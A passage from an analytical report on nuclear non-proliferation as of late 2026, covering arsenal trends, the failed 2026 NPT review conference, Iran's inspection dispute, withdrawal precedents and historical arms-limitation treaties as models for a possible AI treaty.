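| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| World | 9,614 | 9,745 | 4,012 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones, and that work has slowed. The number of usable warheads has grown for nine years in a row from a low of 9,272 in 2017, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

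The latest increase overstates how much the arsenals grew. Of the 131 warheads added in the table, 91 are Russian, and Kristensen and Korda attribute most of those to a reassessment of what Russia already had. China, India and North Korea account for the other 40. Estimates are also getting harder to make because the treaty declarations have stopped and several governments have become more secretive.

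China's build-up is the clearest case of growth among the five nuclear-weapon states. China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the Pentagon thinks it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China used to keep its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, but may now have a few dozen on submarines and mobile launchers. The government still says it would never use nuclear weapons first. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American usable stock.

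The United States and Russia are replacing nearly all of their nuclear forces. The American programme covers land-based missiles, submarines, bombers and the warheads they carry. Article VI does not forbid replacing old missiles, and doing so need not increase the number of warheads. Some of the new weapons, however, are harder to describe as upkeep. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy, despite pledging in 1992 not to, and Russia has tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo.

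The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost estimate. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Such setbacks probably slow the two countries' nuclear programmes more than diplomacy does at present.

France and Britain cut their nuclear forces after the Cold War but have since changed course. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that he had ordered more warheads and that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. In 2010 the British government said it would reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260 and stopped disclosing how many it had.

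### The test ban that never took effect

Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, as promised the year before, but it has not entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

In October 2025 Trump threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". The following February, American officials publicly accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020. They said China had used decoupling, which muffles the shock by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity.

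The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring stations could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the stations had picked up two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that both events were far smaller. The Americans put the alleged test's yield at 10 tons.

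Yeaw has since used the case to attack the treaty. At a public event at the United Nations in October 2026, he argued that its monitoring system cannot verify a ban on all explosions, however small, and he repeated a contested American assessment that Russia had also tested in secret. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the invitation called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

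The 2020 case exposes a gap in what seismic stations can detect. On-site inspections could help close it, but the test-ban treaty allows them only once it is in force, which requires the United States and China to ratify it. As a smaller remedy available in the meantime, the United States, Britain and France proposed in May 2026 that the five recognized nuclear powers work together on detecting tests of any size. CNN reported in October that American officials had discussed with China visits to each other's test sites, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making that proposal.

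### Nuclear weapons on allied soil

The United States keeps an estimated 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. In a war, most of these allies could deliver the bombs with their own aircraft. NATO governments say this complies with the ban on transfers in Article I because the bombs stay in American custody. Critics reply that handing them over in wartime would break the ban, and that pilots from non-nuclear-weapon states already train for the mission.

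Russia may now have a similar arrangement. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus claimed in December 2024 that his country was hosting dozens of Russian nuclear weapons, which would be the first Russia has stationed abroad since the Cold War ended. Satellite images show new fences, guarded garages and a rail link at a depot near Asipovichy. But as of January 2026, Kristensen and Korda had found no conclusive public evidence that the warheads had arrived. Belarus also hosts Russia's Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

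Interest in such arrangements is spreading. Britain plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, Polish officials have offered to host American weapons, and Macron says France is talking to Germany and others about a European role for its arsenal. Fear of Russia and doubts about Trump's commitment to NATO explain much of this. The arrangements may keep some allies from wanting their own bombs, but they also give nuclear weapons a larger role in more countries' defence.

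### How the 2026 review conference failed

All these disputes came up at the parties' eleventh review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft of the final document unusually early to leave time for bargaining. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight as governments objected.

Most of the important cuts were to the section on disarmament. The United Nations record of the closing day compares the first draft with the last and lists what had disappeared or become weaker, including:

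- the urgency of disarmament, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing nuclear weapons indefinitely
- criticism of states for modernising and expanding their arsenals
- a successor to New START, and pledges not to use nuclear weapons first
- moratoriums on producing fissile material, and the closure or conversion of the plants that make it
- legally binding assurances that nuclear-weapon states will not attack non-nuclear members with nuclear weapons
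- concern about nuclear sharing, including possible new arrangements

The final draft called for "constructive dialogue" and noted that this could make future arms control talks easier, but it did not commit anyone to holding those talks.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove language committing them to specific steps. At the same time, they were publicly accusing one another of secret tests and arms racing. They could not agree to limit their weapons, but they shared an interest in keeping other states from setting the terms.

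The test-ban treaty was an exception. The United States tried to remove the language supporting it but failed, because the great majority of states wanted to keep that language. The last draft still stressed that nuclear-weapon states needed to ratify the treaty and maintain their moratoriums on testing. The five nuclear-weapon states were divided on the issue, which probably helped. China declared its support for the treaty at the conference, and France had put the treaty's entry into force on the agenda for talks among the five.

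A plan to make the five nuclear powers answer for their record survived in a weaker form. Under earlier drafts, they would have presented national reports and discussed them with other members in every five-year cycle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an eyewitness account by Elbahtimy (2026), describes how the version issued at midnight before the last day limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary", which the text did not define. That version also dropped a paragraph on North Korea and a reference to the IAEA's safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces occupy. Flatoff and Kimball attribute both deletions to apparent Russian objections.

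One paragraph in the midnight text was still in brackets, the usual sign that the parties had not agreed on it. It called for states to comply with safeguards and ended by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States had made Iran its priority from the first day, when it objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The American delegation insisted that the paragraph name Iran. The Iranians refused to accept this, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on their nuclear sites.

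Article II already bars Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons while it belongs to the treaty. The proposed sentence would have gone somewhat further, because "never" would still apply if Iran withdrew. But the dispute was mainly over whether the conference would single out Iran without mentioning the states that had attacked it.

On the last afternoon, Viet could have put the text to the conference and forced any objector to block it in public. He chose not to so that he could stay neutral. "No one [state] blocked consensus", he told reporters, because he had seen that there was none and had not put the document forward. The United States then tried to get the section on future reviews adopted as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China refused to separate the section from the rest of the text.

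### Who the governments blamed

The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the other members hostage. He called this "disgraceful and embarrassing" and suggested that review conferences might have lost their relevance. Earlier in the conference, Yeaw had accused China of building up its forces and testing in secret. Britain's delegate also blamed Iran, for more than two decades of incomplete cooperation with inspectors. France, the United States and Britain urged all five nuclear-weapon states to begin talks on strategic stability, an appeal aimed in practice at Russia and China.

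Russia's delegate complained that a large group of delegations had come only to settle political scores. Russia and China had criticised the United States for letting New START lapse without a successor. China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said the Americans exaggerated foreign threats to justify spending trillions of dollars on nuclear weapons, and that their proposal for multilateral talks was a way to shift their responsibilities onto others. In closing, China's delegate blamed the failure on the state of international security.

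Iran's representative said the United States, Britain and France were violating the treaty by keeping their arsenals. Ireland, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and other non-nuclear-weapon states that campaign together for disarmament said they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states.

These accounts are partly attempts to avoid blame, but several of them can be true at once. The dispute over Iran explains why there was no document on 22 May, but the nuclear-weapon states were largely responsible for how little the proposed document required of them.

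### Three failures in a row

The two previous conferences also broke down over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on creating a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which the parties had called for in 1995. In 2022, months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

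Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences cannot ignore regional issues but should not focus on them. Shifting the focus would remove the immediate cause of all three failures. But Elbahtimy recalls that the clashes in 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment with weak drafts. In 2026, he saw little enthusiasm for the text even among the treaty's traditional supporters.

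In each case, at least one nuclear-weapon state would rather have no document than give way. In 2026, unlike before, a non-nuclear-weapon state was equally unwilling to give way, and no government had to cast the blocking vote.

### A promise to talk

Contacts among the nuclear-weapon states resumed in the autumn. Officials from all five met in New York in early October for informal consultations, which began in 2010 and have produced no limits on weapons. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, the first summit of its kind. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

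The statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The one hint of movement was that Xi's published remarks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. But Trump told Fox News that same morning that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to its build-up, and that this would be hard for him. If his account is accurate, the condition still stands.

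Russian officials gave different impressions of what would follow. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the next day that there were no grounds for speaking of formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said on 25 November that the foreign ministries would keep working on the topics discussed in Shenzhen and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

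Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the result useful but badly insufficient. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he notes that the five used the same wording about nuclear war in January 2022, and that their earlier statement went further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. He writes that, as of December 2026, the United States is not negotiating with Russia or China in any format.

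### Do failed conferences matter?

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters after the conference that the treaty's legal obligations remain. Inspections do not depend on a final document. Agreement at a conference also doesn't guarantee good conduct. The parties last adopted a substantive document in 2010, and Kimball dates the standstill in disarmament to roughly that time. Even if they had adopted the 2026 draft, it would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to very little.

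Elbahtimy considers this reasoning "self-soothing". He argues that treaties draw their strength from political authority and from members' willingness to keep investing in them, and that three failures in a row are evidence that both are declining. Viet had warned beforehand that the treaty could lose its credibility after another failure, and called the outcome disastrous. Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, described it as another blow to the treaty's central bargain.

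The history of the review conferences supports the pessimists. The non-nuclear-weapon states agreed to make the treaty permanent partly in return for stronger review conferences, and if the conferences cannot produce any agreement, those states have lost much of what they were promised.

The nuclear-weapon states' record is hard to defend even apart from the conferences. Article VI requires negotiations in good faith, and there are none. Nakamitsu also said that the five are wrong to assume that others will keep their non-proliferation promises whatever happens to disarmament. The next review conference will not be held until 2031, because the members did not agree on a proposal by the Netherlands and others to hold it a year earlier.

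## Do states without nuclear weapons still have reason to stay?

A government that doubts that the five nuclear-weapon states will ever disarm may still value the NPT's other benefits, such as civilian nuclear technology and reassurance about its neighbours. But no article of the treaty protects members from attack, and that omission has mattered most for Iran.

### Iran's deal and how it ended

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970. In 2002 it emerged that Iran was building undeclared uranium enrichment plants. The Stimson Center's *The Wall of Mistrust Grows Thicker Between the US and Iran* traces the long diplomacy that followed, which produced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in 2015. In return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to enrich uranium only to 3.67%, enough for power reactors, and to keep no more than 300 kg of it. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time, the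 time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year.

President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the deal's main limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A year later, Iran began to exceed them in steps. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60%.

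Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the centrifuge work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90%. Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That stock contained some 265 kg of the fissile isotope, and the IAEA counts 25 kg as enough for a bomb, so it would yield about ten bombs. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but it has never given a convincing civilian reason for needing so much, and no other state without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to that level.

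On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, for the first time in almost 20 years. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, three against, and 11 abstained. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% was not itself a breach, because the NPT sets no limit on enrichment.

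On the day of the vote, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

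Iran responded in July with a law suspending inspectors' access until its nuclear sites were secure. France, Germany and Britain then used a clause of the 2015 deal known as snapback. PBS's *What to know about the UN reimposing snapback sanctions* explains that negotiators designed the clause so that no country could veto the return of sanctions. Once a party to the deal complained, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China failed to stop this, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran said it would suspend an arrangement for renewed inspections that it had reached with the IAEA less than three weeks earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

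Inspectors kept some access. In November 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that they had been back to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). That access ended with the next war. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its hold on the Strait of Hormuz. The United States blockaded Iran by sea.

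The two governments signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war in June, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The memorandum allowed 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, but that period ended on 17 August without one. In late November Trump threatened new strikes in 2027 if talks failed, and on 5 December he said that the United States was "waiting", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump*. He did not announce a return to talks.

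### What inspectors can still see

The IAEA sent its members a confidential report on Iran on 13 November 2026. Together with Grossi's remarks to the Board a few days later, it gives this picture:

| Site or material | What the IAEA knows |
|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Undamaged. Inspectors visited on 12–15 September, the only inspection of the quarter |
| Enrichment plants bombed in June 2025 | No access since the attack |
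| 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% | Not verified since the attack, though guidelines call for a check every month |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never inspected. Exact location unknown, and the agency cannot tell whether it contains nuclear material |

Diplomats believe the new plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and condition remained unknown (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 7 December, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA had no inspectors in the country (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). He also said Iranian experts would be able to rebuild the damaged installations.

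Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb the sites. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants assurance that what inspectors learn will stay confidential. Iran has grounds for that worry, since an inspection report on a surviving stockpile would help anyone choosing targets. But the safeguards agreement remains binding, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that no technical obstacle has kept inspectors away. Without inspections, a treaty member has material for about ten bombs and nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where all of it is.

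### Why threaten to leave and stay?

On 28 March, a month into the war, Iranian member of parliament Malek Shariati introduced a bill to leave the NPT. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, notes that the Guardian Council, which can veto legislation, would have to review any such law. Another member submitted an urgent proposal in September. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said exit bills were ready and members would pass one quickly once the country's leaders decided, according to Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026).

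Iran's leaders have not decided whether to leave the treaty. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the choice would depend on American behaviour, and that Iran still followed Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons. In an interview summarised in Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), he added that "we do not know what will happen in the future". The Russian state agency Sputnik reported that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, repeated on the day Azizi spoke that Iran had made no decision. In early December 2026 Iran was therefore still a party to the treaty and bound by all of its obligations, but it was not carrying out most of its duties towards inspectors.

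Iran would lose the advantages of that position if it left the treaty. In *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (DW, 2026), security analyst Shahin Modarres says that a member that limits inspections keeps others guessing about its intentions. Formal withdrawal would turn a dispute over compliance into a declaration of intent. The required three months' notice would also give Israel and the United States time to decide whether to attack before Iran could legally do anything it cannot do now.

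Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, gave another reason for Iran to stay. Russia cooperates with Iran at the Bushehr reactor under the treaty and supplies the reactor's fuel, and it would find both harder to justify if Iran left. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament, thinks Iran should leave only once it has a weapon and that even debating withdrawal in parliament does harm, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate.

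Iran can also repeat a threat to leave the treaty. The threat gives European governments and the United States a reason to offer something, while actually leaving would use up that leverage. But Iranian politicians have made the threat for years, and each round that ends in nothing makes the next less believable. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, told DW that withdrawal has never become government policy and that there is no consensus for it.

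All of this reasoning assumes that Iran's leaders want to avoid another attack more than they want a bomb. If they came to expect an attack whatever they did, the three months' notice would matter much less to them. Baghaei has complained that Iran was attacked and its scientists assassinated even though it had been a member since 1970 and, by his account, had kept its commitments. The Board's finding contradicts his claim about commitments but leaves open what Iran now gains from membership.

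### North Korea, Ukraine and Libya

Iranians who want to leave the treaty have a precedent in North Korea, which joined in 1985. Inspectors who arrived in 1992 soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. It suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

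That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the treaty with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served 89 of the required 90 days in 1993. Flatoff calls the withdrawal illegal because North Korea didn't give proper notice. DW notes that some United Nations documents still treat the country's status as uncertain. The treaty's parties have never ruled on the matter, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Nobody has attacked the country since then, but its weapons have brought its people isolation and some of the heaviest sanctions in the world.

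When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, which on paper made Ukraine the world's third-largest nuclear power. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine.

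Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain, which also signed the Budapest Memorandum, have sent Ukraine weapons and money, but the memorandum did not oblige them to.

Libya, an NPT member, had been buying centrifuges and a bomb design from Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government renounced its nuclear weapons programme and let the Americans ship the equipment out. Sanctions ended and Western leaders visited. In 2011 Gaddafi tried to crush an uprising, NATO aircraft intervened under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already described the 2003 bargain, in March 2011, as a way of disarming Libya before invading it.

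### Does disarming invite attack?

Each of these stories is weaker evidence than it first appears for the simple rule they suggest, that states get attacked if they give up nuclear weapons but not if they keep them.

Ukraine had the warheads but never had operational control of them, because Moscow held the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers might have worked around the codes in a year or more, but the country had no plant to maintain or replace warheads, its economy was collapsing, and Russia and the United States both wanted the weapons gone. The real alternative to the memorandum was to try to seize control of the arsenal against the wishes of both, which might have started a war with Russia in the 1990s. If Ukraine had ended up with a working deterrent, it would probably have been safer in 2022, but that outcome was far from assured.

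Libya was years from a nuclear weapon when it gave up its programme. It handed over boxes of parts, and most of its centrifuges had never run. Gaddafi got eight years of trade and recognition in return, and NATO intervened because of a domestic revolt. The Libyan case still gives states some reason to want a bomb, since a working one might have deterred NATO, but a half-built programme would not have.

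The rule also leaves out countries that gave up nuclear weapons and have not been invaded. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet warheads on much the same terms as Ukraine, including the same assurances. North Korea survived for decades without a bomb because its artillery could devastate Seoul and China supported it. The United States considered bombing its reactor in 1994, 12 years before its first test, but held back largely for fear of starting a war.

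Iran fits the rule worst, at least in June 2025. It had never had a nuclear weapon to give up, and Israel attacked because it thought Iran was getting too close to one. That would suggest a state is in most danger when it is just short of a bomb. But the second war does not fit this neatly either. By February 2026 Iran's enrichment plants were in ruins, and the Associated Press lists the targets as Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields. Being further from a bomb did not protect Iran, although its enemies could not be sure how far away it was because of the missing uranium.

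The lesson that remains is narrower and more awkward for the treaty: a government offered a great power's commitment in return for nuclear restraint has to ask how long that power will want to keep it. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran while Iran was observing it, and Russia broke a written promise to Ukraine, which had given up its nuclear weapons. Both powers came to find their commitments inconvenient, and no court or penalty held them to their word.

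### Allies and neighbours that could build one

Most members have little reason to consider leaving the treaty, because nobody threatens them and they have no nuclear programme. Leaving is a practical question for a few states that have the means or the motive to build nuclear weapons.

South Korea comes closest to an open debate. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, 76% of respondents supported an independent nuclear arsenal, the highest share since the institute began asking in 2010. Support was lower among the South Korean officials, scholars and other specialists CSIS surveyed in 2024, with 34% in favour and 53% against. President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that the country might build its own weapons, but three months later he settled for a greater say in American nuclear planning. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, said in Washington in August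 2025 that South Korea would keep to the NPT.

South Korea would have a great deal to lose by leaving the treaty to build a bomb. Reactors supply about 30% of its electricity, and it imports all of their enriched fuel under agreements that forbid military use. American law requires the president to cut off arms sales and most government credit to a non-nuclear-weapon state that tests a bomb. South Korea's economy also depends on exports, which makes it vulnerable to sanctions. And North Korea would have a strong reason to strike in the months before the South's arsenal was ready.

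A state is more likely to move closer to a bomb without building one. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, technology it had pressed the country to give up in the 1970s. It also approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. None of this breaches the treaty, but it would reduce the time a later South Korean government needed to build a bomb if it decided to.

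Japan could build nuclear weapons faster than any other state that lacks them. It has long experience with reprocessing and owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Since 1967 its governments have held to three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, not to make them and not to allow them into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has questioned the third because it would keep American nuclear weapons out of Japan in a crisis. In December 2025 an unnamed official in her office told reporters that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons, and the government responded that the three principles remained in place.

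Japanese public opinion is the opposite of South Korea's. In a 2019 survey by Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, about three-quarters of Japanese respondents wanted their country to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Building a bomb would also endanger Japan's alliance with the United States and the American consent its reprocessing of nuclear fuel depends on, and it would confirm China's worst suspicions.

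Poland has a motive to build nuclear weapons but almost none of the means. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that the country must look at the most modern options, including ones related to nuclear weapons. In practice, Polish leaders have sought a share in American or French weapons. Poland has no enrichment plant, and an American company is to supply its first power reactors. A national weapons programme would endanger the reactor project, break European Union rules on nuclear material, and strain the NATO alliance that Poland relies on against Russia.

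Saudi Arabia has openly tied its choice to Iran's. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018, and again in 2023, that if Iran got a bomb, his country would have to have one too. The decision is his, and there is no public debate about it. The kingdom has no power reactors and no enrichment plant, so a programme of its own would take many years. In September 2025 it signed a mutual defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan. Some Pakistani and Saudi commentators hinted that the pact covered nuclear protection, and Pakistan's defence minister first suggested this and then denied it. If Saudi Arabia built a bomb, it would lose the American reactors it has spent years negotiating for, and probably American weapons as well.

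In all four countries, much of the harm from building a bomb would come from penalties imposed by the United States, so it is less fixed than it looks. As a candidate in 2016, Trump said that Japan and South Korea might be better off with their own weapons. If an American government took that view in office and waived the penalties, South Korea's calculation would change more than it would after any failed review conference.

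### What failure would look like

So far, North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and no new state has acquired nuclear weapons since its test in 2006. In those 20 years, Russia invaded a country that had disarmed, the Iran deal collapsed, and Iran was attacked twice. Even Iran, with the war under way, submitted five working papers to the 2026 review conference, and no group of states was asking to be released from the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reports that the draft that failed at the conference would have reaffirmed the members' core commitments.

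This is evidence of the treaty's strength, but withdrawals are a late sign of trouble. A government that is losing faith in the treaty has good reason to stay a member while it acquires enrichment plants, long-range missiles and trained people, and to leave only at the end, as Ardestani recommends. For years it would look like a satisfied member.

An Iranian withdrawal would be a severe blow to the treaty but would not by itself show that it was failing. In the 23 years since North Korea left, neither South Korea nor Japan has followed. The treaty would be failing if the next withdrawal spread, for example if Iran gave notice and within a few years Saudi Arabia or another neighbour began a weapons programme or shut out inspectors. It would be failing just as clearly if a member in good standing, such as South Korea, built a bomb and its main suppliers and allies kept trading with it as before,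 because other governments would then know that the penalty they had feared was gone.

An earlier warning would come from the inspectors. Iran is currently the only non-nuclear-weapon state known to have a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium that the IAEA cannot account for. A second such state would suggest that others were copying Iran's way of belonging to the treaty. If inspectors instead returned to Isfahan and found the 440.9 kg, the pessimists would lose their best current example.

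## When have rival great powers limited weapons they wanted?

Nobody can force the strongest states to disarm, so when they limited their own weapons, they did so because each thought it would be better off. A treaty limiting transformative AI would have to work in the same way, since the governments signing it would be giving up something they could build themselves. These are the main precedents:

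| Agreement | Limit | Checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers of five navies | Notices to the other parties, own observation | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | All nuclear tests except underground | Each side's own monitoring | Still in force |
| SALT I, 1972, and SALT II, 1979 | Launchers for long-range missiles and, in SALT II, bombers | Satellites | SALT I was a five-year stopgap; SALT II never took effect |
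| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | None | Still in force; Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001, satellites | United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations |
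| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | International inspectors | Still in force, with some violations |

### Fewer battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all adding capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that most admirals expected to decide a naval war. All three were short of money. President Warren Harding invited them, along with France and Italy, to a conference in Washington in November 1921. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened it by listing ships that should be scrapped. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks leaders took part mainly for domestic political advantage. Harding had at first resisted a Senate campaign for such a conference, then took up the idea to reassert his leadership.

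The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each in the long run, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no party could start building one for ten years. The parties had six months to make their surplus ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them.

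Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. In exchange, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, so an American fleet attacking Japan would have to cross the ocean without forward bases. Japanese leaders also knew they would lose a building race. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes a message in which the navy's senior officers conceded that "the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically". American codebreakers were also reading Japan's cables, so American negotiators could confirm the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

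The treaty had no inspectors. Each party had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship and when it laid the keel, and to give the ship's dimensions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of weapons limits since antiquity, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) suggest that the parties assumed they could see for themselves when a battleship was under construction.

Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit to their number, and one in London in 1930 largely succeeded. But Osachi Hamaguchi, the Japanese prime minister who had forced the London treaty through, was shot soon afterwards and later died of his wounds. Opponents of the treaties gradually took over the Japanese navy.

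On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. It now demanded a fleet as large as America's or Britain's. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, answered that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal armaments. By then, governments had also stopped seeing warships as a waste of money, because deficit spending seemed to revive their economies.

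### Nuclear tests and missiles

The nuclear powers spent years discussing a ban on all tests. In September 1961 the United States and Britain proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which each side could detect from a distance. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed such tests, refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission during the final negotiations, describes the treaty they eventually produced in *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban* as a step towards a steadier and cheaper arms race, less proliferation and less radioactive fallout.

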